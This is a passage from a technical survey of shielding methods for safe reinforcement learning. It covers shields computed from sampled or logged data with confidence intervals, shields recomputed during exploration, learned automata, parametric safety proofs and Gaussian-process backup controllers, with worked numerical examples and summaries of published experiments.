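These figures are a reason to want a low estimate of L. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, but never going below the true value. Recorded data can help estimate that value, but data from inside the zone cannot rule out a sharper change outside it. For instance, data from a car that has driven only on dry road are little help in predicting how abruptly its braking would change on ice. If the estimate is too low, the shield could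 allow a speed from which the car cannot stop.

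## Shields built from data collected beforehand

An agent that explores only from inside a safe region may never learn enough to leave it. If designers can get data elsewhere, such as from a simulator or an earlier controller's records, they can avoid this problem by computing a shield before the agent takes its first step. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) turns such data into bounds on each transition probability, calculates the highest risk that the bounds allow, and limits how much risk the agent may take in each episode.

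### Why the observed frequency is not enough

If an action led to a crash in k of n trials, designers could use k/n as a point estimate (a single-number estimate) of its crash probability. This estimate can be zero even when the action is risky. If the true probability is 5% and the designers try the action ten times, they have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no crash. The shield would then treat the action as harmless.

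In a large model, dangerous actions often look harmless by chance. If 1,000 actions each have a 5% chance of causing a crash, about 600 of them will cause none in ten trials. Other actions look more dangerous than they are, but the errors do not cancel out, because the shield blocks actions whose risk is overestimated and permits those whose risk is underestimated. Many of the actions left to the agent are therefore more dangerous than they look. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, add that the best policy for a model can be very sensitive to small errors in its probabilities.

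Designers can keep estimated probabilities above zero by adding a few imaginary observations of each outcome. With four imaginary crashes and four imaginary successes, ten real trials without a crash give an estimated crash probability of 4/18, or 22%. But this estimate depends heavily on the imaginary observations and doesn't show how uncertain it is.

### How many trials a bound takes

Designers can instead compute an interval that very probably contains the true value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an interval that extends on either side of the observed frequency by

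c = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of trials and δ is the acceptable chance that the interval misses the true probability.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and an action crashes the drone in 5 of 100 trials. Then c is about 0.16, so the crash probability could be as high as 21%. To show that it is below 10%, designers need c to be no more than 0.05, which takes

ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,060 trials.

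If the action keeps failing 5% of the time, those trials include about 53 crashes, just to assess one action in one state. The crashes hardly matter in a simulator, but they do with real drones. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials.

Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use, contains the probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the data. Its upper end is the crash probability at which the chance of seeing this few crashes or fewer is only δ/2. For 5 crashes in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 13.5%. 240 trials with 12 crashes would be enough to bring the upper end below 10%.

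Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared several methods for computing confidence intervals and found that Clopper–Pearson intervals work particularly well for probabilities close to 0 or 1. This suits shields, which should permit only actions whose probability of causing a crash is close to 0. The popular Wilson interval can miss the true probability more often than its stated confidence level allows, especially near 0 and 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) therefore uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, even though they are wider and make the shield more conservative.

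All of a shield's intervals must also be right at once, so designers divide δ among the transitions. This raises the number of trials only modestly, because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm. One of the test environments in *Robust Shielding* is a grid with 225 cells and five actions. If any cell might follow any other, there are 253,125 possible transitions. For 95% confidence in all of them together, Hoeffding's formula requires about 3,230 trials of each action in each cell to reach c = 0.05, three times as many as before. But the grid has 1,125 combinations of cell and action, so the total is about 3.6 million trials.

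Knowing the transition graph reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that an action with only one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one. Designers can also skip transitions whose probabilities do not affect the risk they want to bound. Together with the tighter intervals, these shortcuts reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

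Designers also have to decide how many trials to run before they see the results. If they keep adding trials until the shield permits enough actions, the confidence level is no longer valid, because they stop when the data happen to look favourable. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this error in most of the earlier methods they reviewed. They use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously for every number of trials, so designers can stop at any point. Their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

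### Planning for the worst probabilities

An MDP with a lower and an upper bound for every transition probability is called an interval MDP. It is a common type of robust MDP, a model that allows a set of possible probabilities for each action. To compute a robust shield, designers treat the environment as an opponent that may choose any probabilities within the bounds.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all take their worst values. Suppose a drone's move has three possible outcomes:

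| Outcome | Risk from there | Observed frequency | Bounds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Next to a building | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Crash | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.15 |

The worst-case calculation starts with the lower bounds, which add up to 0.67, and assigns the remaining 0.33 to the most dangerous outcomes first. The crash gets 0.13, which brings it to its upper bound, and the position next to the building gets the other 0.20. The worst-case risk is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.20, more than twice the 0.088 calculated from the observed frequencies.

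Worst-case value iteration repeats this calculation throughout the model. Let β(s) be the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from state s. It is 1 in a failure state, and elsewhere

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · β(s′) ].

A computation that starts from zero approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would underestimate it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on β, which they check by confirming that the right-hand side never exceeds it.

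The calculation is also cautious because it treats the uncertainty about each state and action separately. If the same wind blows over the whole city, a gust can't be likely in one cell and rare in the next, but the calculation lets the opponent choose such probabilities. Dropping this simplification would make the shield more permissive, but finding the best policy would then be NP-hard in general.

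A robust shield blocks more actions when the intervals are wider. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, the data show that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk may be as high as 30%, even though it may be only 10%. More data could narrow the interval enough to show whether the risk is above the limit.

### A risk budget for the whole episode

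To limit the risk of a whole episode, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues adapt the risk allowance from the earlier shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. They call it a violation budget and replace the known probabilities with the worst ones the data allow. If the agent has a budget y and assigns y′(s′) to each next state s′, its action must satisfy

max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · y′(s′) ≤ y.

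The episode starts with a risk budget of p, the highest acceptable probability of a failure. Each next state must receive a budget of at least its β, the risk the agent cannot avoid there.

Consider again an agent on a cliff edge that can always step inland to safety. Suppose each step along the edge has a 5% chance of a fall, but the designers know only that the chance is between 2% and 10%. They set p to 30%. For the first step, the shield requires

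0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × y′ ≤ 0.30,

so at most 0.222 remains if the agent survives. After a second step 0.136 remains, and after a third 0.040. A fourth step could cost 0.10, so the agent can't simply take it. The shield does, however, allow the agent to choose at random between stepping along the edge and turning inland. With 0.040 left, it may take a fourth step with a probability of about 40%.

An agent that takes three steps and then turns inland has a true risk of about 14%, less than half the limit. If the shield used the exact probability, it would permit six full steps. If more data narrowed the interval to between 3% and 7%, the shield would permit four.

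The budget makes the shield depend on what the agent has already done. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) instead built a shield that allows a fixed set of actions in each state. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues consider this shield safe but overly conservative.

Choosing a budget for every possible next state would be difficult for a learning algorithm, so the researchers' software lets the agent choose only how to mix its actions. The software sets each next state's budget to that state's unavoidable risk, then raises all the budgets by the same amount until the current budget is used up. This remains safe, but it can waste budget on states where the agent has no use for it.

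### What the guarantee covers

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning that if the true probabilities lie within the bounds, every policy that follows the shield keeps the probability of failure in an episode at or below p. This holds during training and afterwards.

The guarantee combines a confidence level for the bounds with a limit p on the probability of failure in each episode. With 95% confidence and p = 5%, the method has at most a 5% chance of producing bounds that miss some true probability. When the bounds contain all the true values, each episode has at most a 5% chance of failure. Otherwise, the shield may permit a higher chance of failure in every episode, and running more episodes with the same shield doesn't correct the bounds.

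The shield is also provably nearly optimal. For every policy that is safe in the true environment, some policy that follows the shield earns almost as much reward. The gap shrinks to zero as the intervals narrow and β is calculated more precisely. The theorem requires that the agent can keep its risk strictly below p even under the worst probabilities. It applies to the full choice of budgets, not to the simplified rule in the software. It also does not give a practical estimate of how much data is enough, because one version of the bound contains a term that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

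### When the transition graph is unknown

So far, the designers have known which outcomes are possible. Without the transition graph, they also need to rule out outcomes they have never seen, and trials alone can't do that. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has come up tails every time. A finite series of tails can't show whether heads is impossible or only unlikely, but if heads has any chance at all, it will eventually appear. In the same way, a crash with a probability of one in a billion may never appear in the data, but it becomes almost certain over an unlimited time.

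Designers can rule out unobserved outcomes by assuming that every possible outcome of a transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. Once the lower bounds on the observed outcomes' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains for any other outcome, so the designers can treat their list as complete at the chosen confidence level.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on p_min. If an action in the grid world has always led to the same cell, and confidence is divided among all 253,125 possible transitions, about 315 trials are enough when p_min is 5%, but about 16,100 are needed when it is 0.1%. Designers have to choose p_min from knowledge of the environment, and if they set it too high, they may declare a rare crash impossible.

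### Exact models, point estimates and robust shields

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of three tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Allowed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast setting at most 50 times | 50% |
| Media streaming, second version | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% |
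| Grid with bombs, second version | After a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for another step | 1% |
| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 5% |
| Slippery Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 50% |

The experiments compared four shields. One used the exact model and another used point estimates. The other two were robust shields, one with a known transition graph and one with only a known p_min. The researchers sampled each state-action pair between 10 and 20,000 times.

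The shields with point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently exceeded the allowed risk. Both kinds of robust shield stayed within the allowed risk, but with few samples they were much safer than necessary and earned lower rewards. As the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of the shield with the exact model.

With too few samples, sometimes no robust shield existed. In slippery Pac-Man, the intervals could be so wide that no policy met the limit in the worst case. Without the graph, the researchers also needed enough samples to rule out unseen outcomes. Point estimates can yield a shield even from very few samples, but the designers then get no warning that the data are inadequate.

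The test of safety was weak. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three random seeds. A Pac-Man shield that failed 10% of the time, twice the limit, would still have about a 16% chance of appearing to meet it by failing at most twice in 45 episodes. Four of the six tasks also allowed a risk of 50%, far more than would be acceptable for most real machines. In the first streaming task, safety depended only on how often the agent chose the fast setting, so the unknown probabilities did not affect it. The case for the robust shields therefore rests mainly on the proof, though the failures of the point-estimate shields show that estimation errors matter in practice.

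### Where the samples come from

Designers need a simulator to sample every combination of state and action thousands of times. They cannot place a real drone just in front of a wall at full speed 20,000 times. In the grid with bombs, taking 20,000 samples of each combination would require 22.5 million moves, many of them next to a bomb. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish this kind of access from two more limited kinds, in which designers can only restart the system and run it from the beginning, or have only a fixed set of records.

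Brorholt and colleagues object that collecting data beforehand ignores safety during the collection, which makes the approach hard to apply in the real world. They instead update the shield while the agent explores. The objection is weaker for a robot that trains first in simulation, because the shield can already be in place when the robot starts to move.

However, the samples can only be used to estimate the simulator's probabilities. If gusts are half as likely in the simulator as in reality, more samples will narrow the intervals around the wrong value, and the guarantee will apply to the simulator but not to the drone.

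As with shields for known models, the simulator only has to be accurate about what affects safety. For Pac-Man, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues left out the coins, which don't affect safety, and so needed to sample only 4,624 states.

### When only records exist

Sometimes designers have neither a simulator nor permission to experiment, as with a plant that must keep running. They may still have records of an earlier policy. Offline reinforcement learning trains a new policy entirely from such records. Galesloot and colleagues compute a shield from the same data, assuming that the designers also know the failure states and the transition graph.

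Hoeffding's inequality gives the intervals. If the records contain no examples of an action, the interval for each outcome's probability runs from almost 0 to 1. The shield must then treat the worst outcome as almost certain, much like an absolute shield that uses only the graph.

Outcome probabilities can remain very uncertain even after many observations. Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, has 64 cells, four actions and up to three outcomes for each move. With 90% confidence in the whole model, the estimated probability of each outcome has a margin of about 22 percentage points on either side for an action observed 100 times. The shield allows a risk of at most 20%, so it may reject an action that could make the agent slip into a hole, even if that never happened in the records.

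The learning algorithm has its own protection against scarce data. A common method, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever an action appears too rarely in the records and looks for improvements elsewhere. Copying the old policy is safe only if that policy is safe. Galesloot and colleagues therefore first remove forbidden actions from the old policy and divide their probability equally among the rest. If the old policy chose three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield forbids the last, the new probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

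The experiments covered four tasks and were each repeated 1,000 times, which gives much stronger evidence than three seeds. With small datasets, the shielded methods received more reward on average than the unshielded ones, and with large datasets the difference mostly disappeared. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average reward of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, the shielded policies learned from small datasets almost always avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

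The guarantee is weaker than with a violation budget, because this shield has no memory and risks can add up over an episode, as Heck and colleagues point out for similar shields. It also does not hold in states where no action is within the limit, since the shield must then permit the closest ones. The statistics also have a small gap, because the researchers centre their intervals on estimates that include imaginary observations, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency.

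More data made one part of the method less safe. When there was little data and the intervals were wide, the shield permitted an action only if it was much safer than the 20% limit. As more data narrowed the intervals, the shield began to permit actions with risks closer to 20%, and in some tasks the old policy with its forbidden actions removed performed worse. A limit that works well with little data may therefore be too loose with a lot of data.

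The data in these tests came from policies that acted at random at least half the time, and 95% of the time in a task where a boat had to avoid going over a waterfall. These policies often visit dangerous places, so their data is informative, but running them on a real machine would be unacceptable. A careful operator would rarely take risky actions, so the intervals for those actions would stay wide no matter how long the operator worked.

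## Shields rebuilt while the agent explores

If designers have neither an accurate simulator nor records that cover the risky actions, the data for the shield has to come from the agent's exploration. Brorholt and colleagues count the outcomes of the agent's actions while it learns its task, then recompute the shield from those counts. They assume that designers know the failure states and the transition graph, but not the transition probabilities. Every episode begins in the same initial state, so designers also can't test a danger by starting the system just in front of it.

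### Acting, counting and recomputing

The algorithm keeps two tables. One holds the Q-values for the task, and the other records how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first episode, and again after every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm turns the counts into bounds on the transition probabilities and computes a new shield.
2. On 95% of steps, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value.
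3. On the other 5%, it takes a random action, whether or not the shield permits it.
4. After every step, the algorithm updates the Q-value and the count.

By default, the shield permits every action whose worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

The default bounds come from linearly updating intervals, a method that Suilen and colleagues used earlier. These bounds narrow quickly but have no confidence level. If the upper bound on an action's crash probability starts at 1, then with the settings of Brorholt and colleagues, n trials without a crash lower it to 10/(10 + n), which is 10% after 90 trials and 5% after 190.

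Before the first episode, every interval is as wide as possible. If the graph alone shows a way to stay safe from a state, the shield enforces it, much like an absolute shield. In all other states, every action looks equally bad, almost certain to end in failure, so the fallback rule permits them all. The agent has almost no protection in those states until the first update. In the experiments, the pessimistic shields relied mainly on the fallback rule during the first 1,000 episodes.

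### Risky, or not yet tried

More episodes do not always improve the shield. Suppose a drone can pass a building on the left or right. It has flown left 200 times and crashed 16 times, so the upper bound for that route is (10 + 16)/(10 + 200), or about 12%. It has flown right only five times, without a crash, so the upper bound for that route is 10/15, or about 67%. Neither route meets the 5% limit, so the fallback rule applies and permits only the left one.

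If the drone follows the shield, it now flies left every time. The bound for the left route settles at its true crash rate of, say, 8%, while the bound for the right route stays at 67% even if that route is perfectly safe. Brorholt and colleagues observed that exploration can stop this way because a pessimistic shield does not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions with too little data.

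This is why the random actions bypass the shield. With two actions available, the drone flies right on 2.5% of its visits. After about 3,800 more visits it has flown right 100 times, which lowers the bound to 9%, close enough to the left route's figure for the shield to permit both. After 190 flights to the right, the bound reaches 5% and the shield forbids the left route. But if the right route had been deadly, the drone would have crashed 95 times during those 3,800 visits.

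Because of the bypass, the shield cannot strictly guarantee safety during training. An episode of 100 steps includes five unchecked actions on average, and one of them can commit the agent to a long stretch of danger. In the "crossroads" task from the earlier discussion of horizons, the dangerous road ends in failure 40.1% of the time. An agent that chooses a road at random in 5% of episodes takes the dangerous one in 2.5% of all episodes and fails in about 1%, even if the policy it is learning never fails.

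When the researchers instead restricted random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found an acceptable route. This made no significant difference to the reward in some tasks, because the first route was good enough, but in two others the agent missed better routes.

Designers can also make the shield optimistic, so that it uses the lowest risk compatible with the data. Such a shield would let the drone fly from the start. However, it blocks a dangerous action only after the agent has collected evidence of the danger, often by failing, and the shield has been updated with that evidence.

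### Five test environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations, each with 100 repetitions. The tasks had between 202 and 2,000 states. With the default shield, which is pessimistic, the final policies performed as follows:

| Task | Danger | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Coming too close to a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator while walking around it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
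| Sinkholes | Slipping into one of several holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Slipping on the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Being dragged into a gravity well near the checkpoints | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Shielding helped most in the gravity task. Without a shield, the agent earned an average reward of 30.35, but its final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes. A shield computed from the exact model reduced the failure rate to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. With the adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe but earned less than half as much reward. On the crossroads, the unshielded agent took the dangerous road, with a reward of 9.57 and a failure rate of 40.1%. Both unshielded agents had trained with a strong penalty for failures, but frequent rewards outweighed it.

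All these rates describe policies after training. During training, agents with the adaptive shield failed about as often as agents with the exact-model shield in most tasks. Unshielded agents generally failed more often, especially in the crossroads and gravity tasks.

In the aircraft task, the final policy's failure rate was above the nominal 5% limit, and pessimistic shields were no safer than optimistic ones. Brorholt and colleagues explain this much as in the drone example. The agent first found an imperfect route, which looked relatively safe because the agent had more data about it, and a pessimistic shield then kept the agent there. An optimistic shield left the agent free to look for safer routes. Learning how the other plane moves also took more data than learning about stationary obstacles, so the shield mostly used its fallback rule.

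Point estimates can also keep an agent from exploring. In the antlion task, an agent whose shield used them almost never left the area around its starting point. The estimates included nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome, so an untried action with one harmless and one fatal outcome started with an estimated crash probability of 50%. This probably made most of the map look deadly.

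Hoeffding's inequality can add a confidence level to the bounds, but the pessimistic shields based on it sometimes remained too imprecise to find actions within the limit. The intervals were also recomputed from the same growing data without adjusting the confidence level for repeated updates, so a stated confidence of 90% at one update does not apply to all the updates together.

Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the aircraft task, the final failure rate was 12.9% with an update every 250 episodes and 7.0% with one every 2,000. In the gravity task, the failure rate was 0.0% with the frequent updates and 8.2% with the rare ones, but the reward was also lower with the frequent updates, at −2.32 compared with 12.92. An early update is based on less data, so it may fix the agent on a poor route or keep it away from rewarding places.

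The horizon also needs tuning for each task, as the earlier results for crossroads and gravity showed. A designer who does not know the probabilities has little basis for choosing a horizon before training.

Each update also disrupts learning. In three tasks, the reward fell after the first update, then recovered as the policy adapted. To the agent, a new shield is effectively a new environment. Oh and colleagues proved that a shield need not prevent an agent from finding the best safe policy, but their theorem assumes a fixed shield, so it does not apply here. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, but they did not test this.

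### Learning the states as well

Designers may be unable to list the possible states for a car that steers by camera, let alone the transitions between them. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, built a shield for such cases using only the agent's experience and a rule defining undesired behaviour. The learning agent used the full observations, while the shield used a simplified version with a limited number of values.

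The method learns an automaton. It first treats every history (the sequence of events since the start of an episode) as a separate state, then merges histories that seem to have the same future. For instance, a water tank that gained ten litres holds as much as one that gained twelve and lost two. If the same later actions had the same results after both histories, the algorithm merges them into one state. Once the agent has made the tank overflow after one history, the shield can block the same mistake after the other, even if the agent has never made it there.

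The standard merging algorithm, RPNI, merges two histories unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training, there are few data to provide contradictions, so the algorithm merges situations that are different. A safe action can then look unsafe because it once went wrong in a different situation. Waga and colleagues therefore merge histories only if they share a long enough sequence of later events. They also treat actions without data as safe, so that the shield does not block every unfamiliar action.

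As with the optimistic shields, the agent usually has to fail before the shield can recognize a danger. The proof of safety applies only in the limit, once the agent has explored all the actions the shield allows in long enough episodes. It also assumes that the moves of the agent and the environment fully determine the result, and the researchers removed any other randomness from their test tasks. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow random outcomes even when the graph is unknown, but only if designers can list the states.

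Waga and colleagues ran each of seven tasks 30 times. In every task, their shield led on average to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than either no shield or an earlier method for unknown environments. In a car-racing game, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% compared with no shield. In a small grid with a second robot moving at random, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, which is still a very large number of failures for a real robot.

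The shielded agents' final policies in that grid were also less safe, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for agents trained without a shield. The researchers think the merging sometimes blocked useful exploration as well as dangerous exploration. In most of the other tasks, the shielded agents earned the highest rewards. Learning the automaton lengthened a training run by up to two and a half hours.

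*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) extended the idea to random outcomes. Its algorithm learns an MDP from the agent's recorded runs, with states that represent only what matters for safety. The first shield permits everything, and the algorithm then repeatedly explores, learns a new MDP and computes a new shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the automaton with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Brorholt and colleagues report that this method learns the shield first and adjusts the shield's safety threshold in a later phase of reinforcement learning.

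### Known equations with unknown parameters

The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues bounds each action in each state separately, so a hundred safe moves in one cell provide no information about the next cell. Designers who know the form of the equations of motion need far less data, because the same few unknown numbers apply everywhere. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses such equations to build shields that become more permissive during operation and are still provably safe.

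One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. At each control step, the agent requests an acceleration u, where full braking is u = −B. The train's actual acceleration is

θu + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. Weak brakes mean a low θ, and a steady downhill slope raises φ. If the designers know that θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least

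b = θ_low · B − φ_high.

The shield permits a request if the train could still stop in time after following it until the next control step. Let x be the train's position, v its speed, T the longest time between control steps, a the highest acceleration the bounds allow for this request, and e the point it must not pass. For a request to accelerate, the condition is

x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ e.

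An expert proves once, using proof software, that this rule is safe for any bounds that contain the true values. The shield then only has to insert the current bounds. Suppose B is 1 m/s², and the train starts with θ_low = 0.6 and φ_high = 0.1. Its guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s², so it needs 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.85 and lower φ_high to 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.8 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 250 metres.

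The train can collect these measurements anywhere on the track. Gentle braking a kilometre before the stopping point provides information about the same θ that matters just before that point. The agent therefore largely avoids needing dangerous data to learn to act safely, but only because the designers already know the equation.

The measurements are noisy, so the bounds need a margin. If the noise in a measured acceleration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², a margin of 0.28 m/s² limits the probability that a bound is wrong to one in 100 million. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the margin to 0.056 m/s².

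Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the acceptable probability that any bound is ever wrong. A budget of one in a million allows 100 bounds, each with at most a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. When the budget is used up, the shield continues to protect the train using its last bounds for θ and φ, which remain valid. Feng and colleagues prove that the entire run is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget, however long it lasts and whatever the agent does. This guarantee covers all the training if it takes place in a single run.

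The agent may learn how to allocate the budget and which measurements to average, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the most favourable result. For a similar reason, the software never uses a measurement in more than one control step.

The unknown can also be a function, such as the slope at each point of the track. The designers then need a limit k on how much its effect on the train's acceleration can change per metre. A measurement taken d metres away gives a bound weaker by kd. Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but includes some from further away, so the best combination depends on the situation.

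The proof requires valid initial bounds, a starting position from which the train can stop, and a correct description of the noise. The true θ and φ must also stay constant. If the rails ice over, a bound measured on dry rails may no longer hold, and the proof would then not apply.

### When the environment changes

Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues point out in *Fear Field* that after the dynamics change significantly, a shield computed from old data cannot guarantee safety until its model is updated. If the algorithm weights all observations equally, its estimates adjust more slowly the more data it has from before the change. For example, after 1,000 trials on a dry road without a skid, ten skids on ice would raise the estimated chance of skidding to only about 1%.

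*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) gradually reduces the weight of old observations. Each time the system takes an action in a state, the algorithm multiplies the earlier counts for that state and action by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count of the observed outcome. With λ = 0.9, the counts for a state and action level off at a total of about ten, however many more trials there are.

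This approach was tested on traffic lights, with a shield that overrode the usual controller to balance the queues. In one simulation, traffic on one road suddenly rose to 65% of all arriving cars. The algorithm recomputed the shield every 500 seconds, and total waiting time was orders of magnitude lower than with the controller alone. But the shield could learn from several failures in this test because a long queue is less serious than a crash.

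Forgetting is riskier when failures are rare. With λ = 0.9, a single crash raises the estimated crash probability to about 10%. After 22 trials without a crash, the estimate falls to 1%, even if the true risk is still 5%. A larger λ keeps the crash in the estimate for longer but also delays its response to a real change in risk.

If designers know that only a few hidden quantities vary, the shield can estimate those instead of every transition. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this for quantities such as friction and gravity in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*. According to the project's web page, *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, the method infers these quantities during operation with function encoders, which are neural networks that learn a set of basic motion patterns beforehand. During operation, the method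 then only has to estimate the weight of each pattern. The safety guarantee is probabilistic.

In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot, a Turtlebot 2, with a shield based on an approximate model. The robot learned with minimal human intervention. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses equations of motion to calculate the states from which a system can stay safe under the worst disturbances. The shield becomes more conservative where the robot's behaviour does not match the model, but it must detect the mismatch while the robot still has room to stop.

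## Fixed backup controllers with learned dynamics

Designers often know how to keep a machine safe in one small region without knowing exactly how it behaves elsewhere. For example, an engineer may be able to keep a nearly upright pole balanced on a cart but not predict what happens when the cart is moving fast and the pole is leaning. A shield can then use a fixed backup controller for the region the designers understand and learn from data how the machine moves outside it.

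As in model predictive shielding, the shield accepts an action only if the backup controller could still return the machine to a safe state afterwards. Here the shield predicts that return with a learned model, so it must also account for how wrong the model might be. Most of this work therefore uses Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction.

### Predictions with error bars

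A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from measurements, on the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs. Designers can start with a rough model of the machine and let the Gaussian process learn the model's error. Suppose they have measured this error exactly at one point and found the value e. At a distance d from that point, the Gaussian process predicts

error = ρe, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

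Here s is the typical size of the error before any measurements, and the length scale ℓ sets how far a measurement remains informative.

Suppose the rough model of a vehicle assumes that it brakes at 4 m/s² at every speed, and the Gaussian process has s = 0.5 m/s² and ℓ = 4 m/s. In a test at 6 m/s, the vehicle decelerates at 3.6 m/s². The Gaussian process then predicts a deceleration of 3.65 m/s² at 8 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.24 m/s². At 14 m/s, it predicts 3.95 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.50 m/s², both almost the same as before the test.

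The formulas are longer with many noisy measurements, but the pattern is the same. If designers also know a limit on how irregular the true function can be, they can calculate a factor β such that, with high probability, the prediction is within β standard deviations of the true value at every point.

### From a stable region to a way back

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a controller that stabilizes the system in a small region. As in Bastani's method for finding invariant sets, they use a function V that grows as the system moves away from balance. A region where V(x) ≤ c is safe under a controller if every state in it, apart from the balance point, satisfies

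V(μ(x)) + L β σ(x) < V(x),

where μ(x) is the predicted next state, σ(x) is its uncertainty and L limits how fast V can change. If V is 1.0 now and the prediction is 0.90, an error margin of 0.05 is small enough to pass, but a margin of 0.15 is not. The algorithm takes measurements inside the region to reduce the margin, then looks for a controller that makes the region larger. It trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without the pendulum ever falling.

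This method must check a fine grid of states, which becomes impractical with many state variables. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* says the method also relies on someone resetting the system at every time step.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps the backup controller and its safe region fixed. For a car, the controller might hold the vehicle near the centre of the lane at low speed. The car may leave the safe region as long as the algorithm has a plan that leads back to it. To check a plan, the algorithm surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability.

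The ellipsoids grow because each prediction starts from an uncertain state. With a single state variable, an ellipsoid is just an interval. If the current state may be up to r from the centre of its interval, the next prediction adds an error of up to

βσ + Mr²/2 + Kr,

where M limits the curvature of the rough model and K limits how fast its error changes. Suppose βσ = 0.02, M = 1 and K = 0.2, and the rough model leaves the interval's width unchanged. An interval that extends 0.10 on either side then grows to 0.145 after one step, 0.20 after two and 0.29 after three. This caution supports a strong guarantee, that with high probability the system never breaks a constraint. It also limits how far ahead the algorithm can usefully plan. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to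 a reinforcement learning task with a cart and pole.

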